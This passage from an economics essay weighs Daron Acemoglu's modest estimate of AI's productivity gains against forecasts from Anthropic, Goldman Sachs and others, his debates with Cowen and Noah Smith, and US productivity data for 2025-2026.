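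Other institutions' estimates were closer to Acemoglu's. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects several that use Acemoglu's method. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, counted 40% of GDP as exposed to AI but kept Acemoglu's 23% profitable share. It expects a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. An IMF study of Europe found about 0.2 points a year over five years, and a paper for the European Central Bank found 0.3 points of TFP for the euro area.

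### How much firms are using AI

People are more likely to have tried AI than firms are to have built it into their work. Fruits and Stout (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40% of working-age American adults said they were using AI tools by late 2024. Filippucci and colleagues found adoption rates of only 5% to 15% across countries in official business surveys from about the same time.

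The business figure suits the formula better, because the formula should count only work that AI has actually made cheaper. But it cannot simply replace the profitable share. The OECD economists assume that a firm with AI uses it in every exposed task, and many firms will use it in only a few. If 40% of firms adopt AI and each uses it in half of its exposed tasks, the right number to multiply by is 20%, which is below Acemoglu's 23%.

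A firm may also gain less overall than the savings on single tasks suggest. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found in Danish administrative data that adopting chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. This evidence is indirect, since workers could produce more without earning more or working fewer hours. But it is a reason not to assume that an hour saved in an experiment becomes an hour's worth of extra output.

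### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took 100,000 conversations and asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with it. The average estimated time saving was about 80%. They matched the conversations to the O*NET list of tasks, weighted each task by its share of US wages, and assumed no gain in tasks that did not appear in the sample. They estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth.

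The estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that models do not improve in that time. It also depends on Claude's estimates of how long tasks take. The researchers checked these against records of 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own forecasts. But Claude has no data on how long people spend correcting its work after the conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledges that controlled experiments have found smaller time savings, ranging from 56% to below zero.

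Anthropic's method gives large time savings even more weight. It measures each gain as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the time a task takes without AI to the time it takes with AI. A task that takes a fifth as long with AI therefore counts as a gain of 161% (ln 5 = 1.61), compared with 80% under Acemoglu's method.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) corrected the estimate two months later for tasks that Claude fails to complete. It multiplied each task's saving by its success rate, again as judged by Claude. This lowered the estimated gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the chat app and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

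They then allowed for bottlenecks, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in a job, the estimates fall to 0.8 and 0.6 points. The estimates also depend on how Appel and colleagues treated rare tasks. They left out any task that made up less than 0.02% of conversations, which reproduced the earlier 1.8. Without that cut-off, the uncorrected estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

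Anthropic's corrected figures are closer to Acemoglu's than they look. Converted to TFP with Anthropic's labour share of 0.6, they come to between 0.36 and 0.48 percentage points a year if everyone adopts AI. If firms used AI for only 23% of the work it could help with, the gain would be roughly 0.08 to 0.11 points, not much above Acemoglu's 0.064. Anthropic assumes far larger savings per task than he does, but most of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about how widely firms will use AI.

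### Whether hard tasks deserve a discount

Acemoglu's discount for hard-to-learn tasks lowers his estimate by a fifth, from 0.66% to 0.53%. The Claude data offer a partial test of this discount. In the chat app, Appel and colleagues found that AI made tasks requiring a college education about 12 times faster, compared with 9 times for those requiring only high school. Success rates were a little lower for the college-level tasks, but not enough to cancel their larger speedup. Longer tasks failed more often. Among business users, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more.

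The decline in success on longer tasks is becoming less of a problem. METR, which tests what AI models can do, has found that each new generation succeeds at longer tasks, so newer models may do better than the Claude data from November 2025 suggest. But a long task need not be hard in Acemoglu's sense. A week of programming can be easy-to-learn if a test shows whether the program works, and a ten-minute diagnosis can be hard-to-learn. Progress on long software tasks is therefore weak evidence against his discount. The success rates don't settle whether the discount is right either, because Claude rates its own work from a transcript, and its ratings are least reliable where success is hard to see.

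### An estimate based on investment

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, including the former Bank of England policymaker Jonathan Haskel, divide the economy into two parts instead of adding up tasks. The upstream part produces intangible capital, which is economists' term for commercial knowledge such as software, research, designs and marketing. The downstream part uses that knowledge to make everything else.

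In this model, AI raises labour productivity in two ways. First, it makes the upstream part, knowledge production, more efficient, which raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's size. If knowledge production were 10% of the economy and AI raised its TFP growth by 2 percentage points a year, the direct effect would be 0.2 points a year. Second, downstream firms invest in more of the now cheaper software and designs, which makes their workers more productive.

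The authors expect AI to have a larger effect than earlier inventions mainly because of the size of the upstream part. Steam engine production reached 4% of British GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. Software production is already at about 4% in some countries, and all intangible investment is at 10% to 15%. They estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

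This is a long-run rate, not a forecast for a particular decade, and it includes some of the effect on research that Acemoglu left out. It also depends on how much better AI is than an average new technology, which the authors have to assume. They base their projections partly on the recent growth of investment in software, and treat software's contribution since 2017 as a sign that AI is already raising productivity. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and much of the software firms bought in those years probably had little to do with AI.

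## Acemoglu's replies and the productivity data, 2024 to 2026

Acemoglu has defended his estimate mostly in interviews. He gave an early one in June 2024 to Goldman Sachs, whose forecast he had criticised. The bank's report for investors, *Gen AI* (2024), printed it alongside a reply from Joseph Briggs, one of the economists who made the forecast.

### The debate with Goldman Sachs

By then Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by 0.53% and GDP by 0.9% over the next ten years. Briggs estimated 9.2% for TFP and 6.1% for GDP. His TFP figure is larger because it is the gain once the whole economy has adopted AI, while his GDP figure is the gain by 2034, when he expected adoption to be incomplete. The GDP forecasts both cover ten years, and they differ by a factor of about seven, much less than the factor of 17 between the TFP figures.

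Briggs also broke down the 8.7-point gap in TFP. Half of it, 4.3 points, came from Acemoglu's assumption that AI would be profitable in only 23% of exposed tasks. Briggs assumed that firms would eventually automate all of them, or 25% of all work, though he was "very sympathetic" to the argument that many might not be worth automating within ten years. Another 2.4 points came from new tasks and from displaced workers moving into new jobs. Briggs thought Acemoglu was mistaken to leave these out, and cited research by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

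Acemoglu agreed that they differed more about timing than about what AI could eventually do. He thought AI might revolutionise science, but in 20 or 30 years. He also doubted the industry's belief that models would keep improving as developers added data and computing power. He said that twice as much text from Reddit might make a model better at casual conversation without helping it fix a customer's video service. He answered Autor's finding by saying that new occupations were "not a law of nature" and depended on which technologies people chose to develop.

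### Holding to the estimate

In an August 2024 commentary for Fortune, Acemoglu warned that hype about AI would probably last and do more damage than experts expected. He pointed out that TFP grew by about 2% a year from the 1950s to the early 1970s, but has grown by only around 0.5% a year since the 1980s, despite computers and the internet.

He returned to this record in February 2026 in *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an episode of MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast *Me, Myself, and AI*. He said the number of US patents had quadrupled in 40 years, while productivity was growing more slowly than in the "boring pre-digital days". Some economists blame the statistics, which may miss improvements in quality. Acemoglu accepted that this was partly true. But he said the statistics had also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics, and yet life expectancy and the drug industry's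 output had both clearly risen. He saw no comparable evidence of huge gains from AI.

That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a huge gain has already happened, but it is a weaker reply to the forecasts he was disputing in 2024, since Briggs also expected little effect for the first few years.

In June 2026 Acemoglu was still giving nearly the same estimates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, a profile for Fortune, reported them as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over ten years, about 5% of tasks profitably automated, and a GDP gain of 1% to 1.5%. The 0.55% figure dates from his April 2024 draft. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at almost all mental work). He did not think AI companies were near it.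 He thought a better route was tools that let workers offer things they could not offer before, as podcasts had done for news.

### The exchange with Cowen

Three weeks later, on 15 July 2026, Acemoglu spoke with Tyler Cowen, who had criticised his method in 2024. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Cowen pointed out that Anthropic had become a trillion-dollar company, that its revenue was growing rapidly and that models seemed to be improving ever faster. He asked whether Acemoglu wanted to revise his estimates.

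Acemoglu said that today he would change the numbers in his 2024 paper, but would write its way of thinking about AI's contribution and its warning about the industry's "crazy estimates" exactly the same way. Models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that businesses need in order to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, made the future more uncertain because they might help developers build those applications. He said it would be "a game-changer" if small and medium-sized firms could buy such products off the shelf within two or three years. He still expected progress to be fairly slow, and would raise his estimate "a little bit, but not radically".

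Acemoglu did not give a new figure. As a rough guide, the two more generous inputs he tried in 2024 together give a gain of about 1.2% over ten years, which is still only a little over 0.1 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu told Cowen that AI would raise productivity through cost savings and through "doing new things", but his 2024 estimate counts only the savings. If he added the new things, he might have to revise the estimate by more than progress in models alone would justify.

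Cowen then said that an IT boom that looks unexciting today had raised productivity growth by at least half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. He said he would be shocked if AI did less, and asked whether half a point was something to expect. Acemoglu said it would be "an amazing thing" and that he wished it were so, but he objected to the choice of years because businesses had been making the investments behind that boom for 20 years. The fair comparison, he said, was the whole period from about 1980, or even the mid-1970s, to 2008, when productivity grew quickly at times but not especially fast overall. He expected the same pattern from 2024 to 2034, with "one or two years of very rapid growth" in an otherwise modest decade.

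Acemoglu is right that a few good years are a poor guide to a technology's whole effect. But the fast growth that Aghion and Bunel used for comparison lasted from 1996 to 2007, longer than the decade he is forecasting. His comparison works only if 2024 was near the start of AI's investment phase, like 1980 for computers, rather than near the end, like 1995.

The years of rapid productivity growth are also hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate. If AI added half a percentage point to TFP growth in one year, that would be about three quarters of the 0.66% he allows for the decade, and two such years would exceed it. Either the rapid growth mostly has other causes, or AI will have to lower productivity in other years, or he needs to revise his estimate by more than a little.

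### Noah Smith and the labour-scarcity paper

In 2024 the economics blogger Noah Smith criticised Acemoglu for leaving new tasks out of his estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Smith's Noahpinion post *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* was partly a response to an interview in which Acemoglu told Bloomberg that "a lot of money is going to get wasted" on AI. Smith took up an argument by another blogger, Maxwell Tabarrok, who had noticed that Acemoglu had once used the same model to study how new tasks contribute to growth. The omission therefore looked arbitrary, and Smith thought it came close to assuming the conclusion.

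Yet Smith supported Acemoglu's claim that the industry neglects useful new tasks. He talks to many AI engineers and founders but could not recall any of them discussing new jobs for people. He blamed a lack of imagination, since it is much easier to picture a machine doing an existing job than to invent a new job. He thought entrepreneurs could still find new uses for AI, as factory owners eventually did with electricity.

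Smith's 2026 criticism concerns a new paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott on falling birth rates. They found that GDP per working-age adult grew faster in countries with lower birth rates, and that wages grew faster in American local labour markets with lower birth rates. Their explanation is that a shortage of young workers pushes businesses to develop and adopt labour-saving technology. As evidence, they report more labour-saving patents in places with low birth rates, and faster TFP growth across countries and industries.

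Smith argues that Acemoglu's positions are inconsistent. If automation makes up for a shrinking workforce by raising productivity and wages, it is strange to predict that AI will add less than 0.53% to TFP in ten years, or to warn, as Acemoglu did in a 2021 paper, that AI may push down wages without making workers more productive.

Cowen had asked Acemoglu a similar question in July, about whether the birth-rate paper conflicted with his earlier work with Pascual Restrepo. Acemoglu agreed that it was "a more positive vision" but saw no conflict. He and Restrepo had written a forerunner of the paper using the same task-based model. In that model, automation can be very valuable when it responds to a shortage of workers, which he thought was most likely in manual work. He added that a good outcome was not guaranteed, because a society could get excited about the wrong kinds of AI and miss the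 chance.

This answers most of the charge as it applies to the 2024 estimate. A study of many technologies over decades can find large gains from automation even if one technology adds little in its first ten years. Generative AI also does mostly office work, where Acemoglu expects fewer shortages. The 2021 warning is harder to reconcile with the new paper. Neither man mentioned that an ageing workforce is also a reason to raise the 23% profitable share in Acemoglu's formula, because firms can profitably automate more tasks if workers become scarcer and their wages rise.

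Smith also doubts the birth-rate findings. The link across countries is no longer statistically significant after controls for education, urbanisation and other differences. For the United States, he suspects that talented people moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which would have raised wages there whatever the birth rate. If he is right, the paper is weaker evidence that automation is beneficial, and Acemoglu has less to reconcile.

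### US productivity growth in 2025 and 2026

Official figures for labour productivity have been good but erratic. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, and 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). These rates show how much productivity would grow if one quarter's growth continued for a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts actual growth between those two quarters at 2.1%, so growth in the three quarters before the latest one must have averaged only about 1.6% a year.

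Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and co-author of the customer service study that Acemoglu used, has argued that an AI-driven productivity boom is under way. The timing is a problem for this view. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

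Other economists doubt that better technology explains the pickup. When demand is strong, firms run their machines longer and get more out of their existing staff, so output per hour rises even if nobody has found a better way of working. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for this effect, and also after a separate adjustment based on hours worked. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. Based on the data available by July 2026, he thought TFP was falling that year.

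Mihov was speaking to the Chinese news outlet Yicai for Feng's (2026) article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Furman told the same outlet that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, which would be between a third and a half of the GDP gain that Acemoglu expects over ten years. Furman thought that perhaps 10% of firms had learned to use AI well and were gaining a lot from it, that most had barely started, and that some had become temporarily less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use it. He expected labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year.

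Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, so the small gains so far don't mean that they share Acemoglu's forecast. They also think AI is already speeding up research, citing, among other examples, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which was one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In 2024 Acemoglu expected such changes to take decades.

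A boom can also be hard to recognise while it is happening. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. The productivity boom that Cowen cites was already well under way by then.

### Why data centres raise GDP but not TFP

AI has had a much clearer effect on spending than on productivity. By the third quarter of 2026, American investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that the extra investment had raised output by only about 0.3% of GDP, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom.

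The effect on GDP is small because about three quarters of the investment is imported. For example, a company might build a data centre with $75 million of foreign chips and $25 million of American construction. Statisticians would add $100 million to investment and subtract $75 million for imports, so GDP would rise by $25 million.

Even that $25 million is not a gain in TFP, because the builders worked extra hours and used extra machinery to produce it. Once the data centre opens, the chips become part of the country's capital and can raise output per hour by giving workers more computing power. But TFP rises only if businesses get more output from the chips than would be expected from their cost. If the chips stand idle while firms learn to use them, measured TFP falls, because capital has grown and output has not.

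Furman therefore left productivity out of the calculation. He thought AI was beginning to make the economy more productive as well, but described the signs as "debatable and not large".

### What would contradict Acemoglu

The effect Acemoglu predicts is too small to confirm with the statistics. If TFP growth would otherwise have been 0.5% a year, his 0.064 percentage points would raise it to 0.564%, but the official growth rates quoted above have only one decimal place.

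Averaging TFP growth over a decade helps, but not enough to detect an effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates. Suppose that TFP growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and that each year's variation is independent of the last. The ten-year average would then have a margin of error (two standard errors) of about 0.6 points, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.064 points a year. Economists would need about a thousand years of data to detect an effect that small reliably.

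A gain much smaller than 0.6 points would be enough to prove Acemoglu wrong. His formula gives just under 0.3 points a year even if AI is profitable in every exposed task. A sustained contribution above that would mean that AI affects more of the economy than he assumed, saves more on each task, or adds to productivity in ways he left out. A contribution of that size would correspond to about half a point a year of labour productivity growth, the number Cowen proposed.

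AI could therefore add several times what Acemoglu predicts without economists seeing it in the TFP figures. They would have to study individual firms and measure how much of the firms' work AI has made cheaper, and by how much. An effect as large as Furman forecasts, one percentage point a year on labour productivity, should be visible in the national statistics by 2034, although economists would still have to show that AI caused it.
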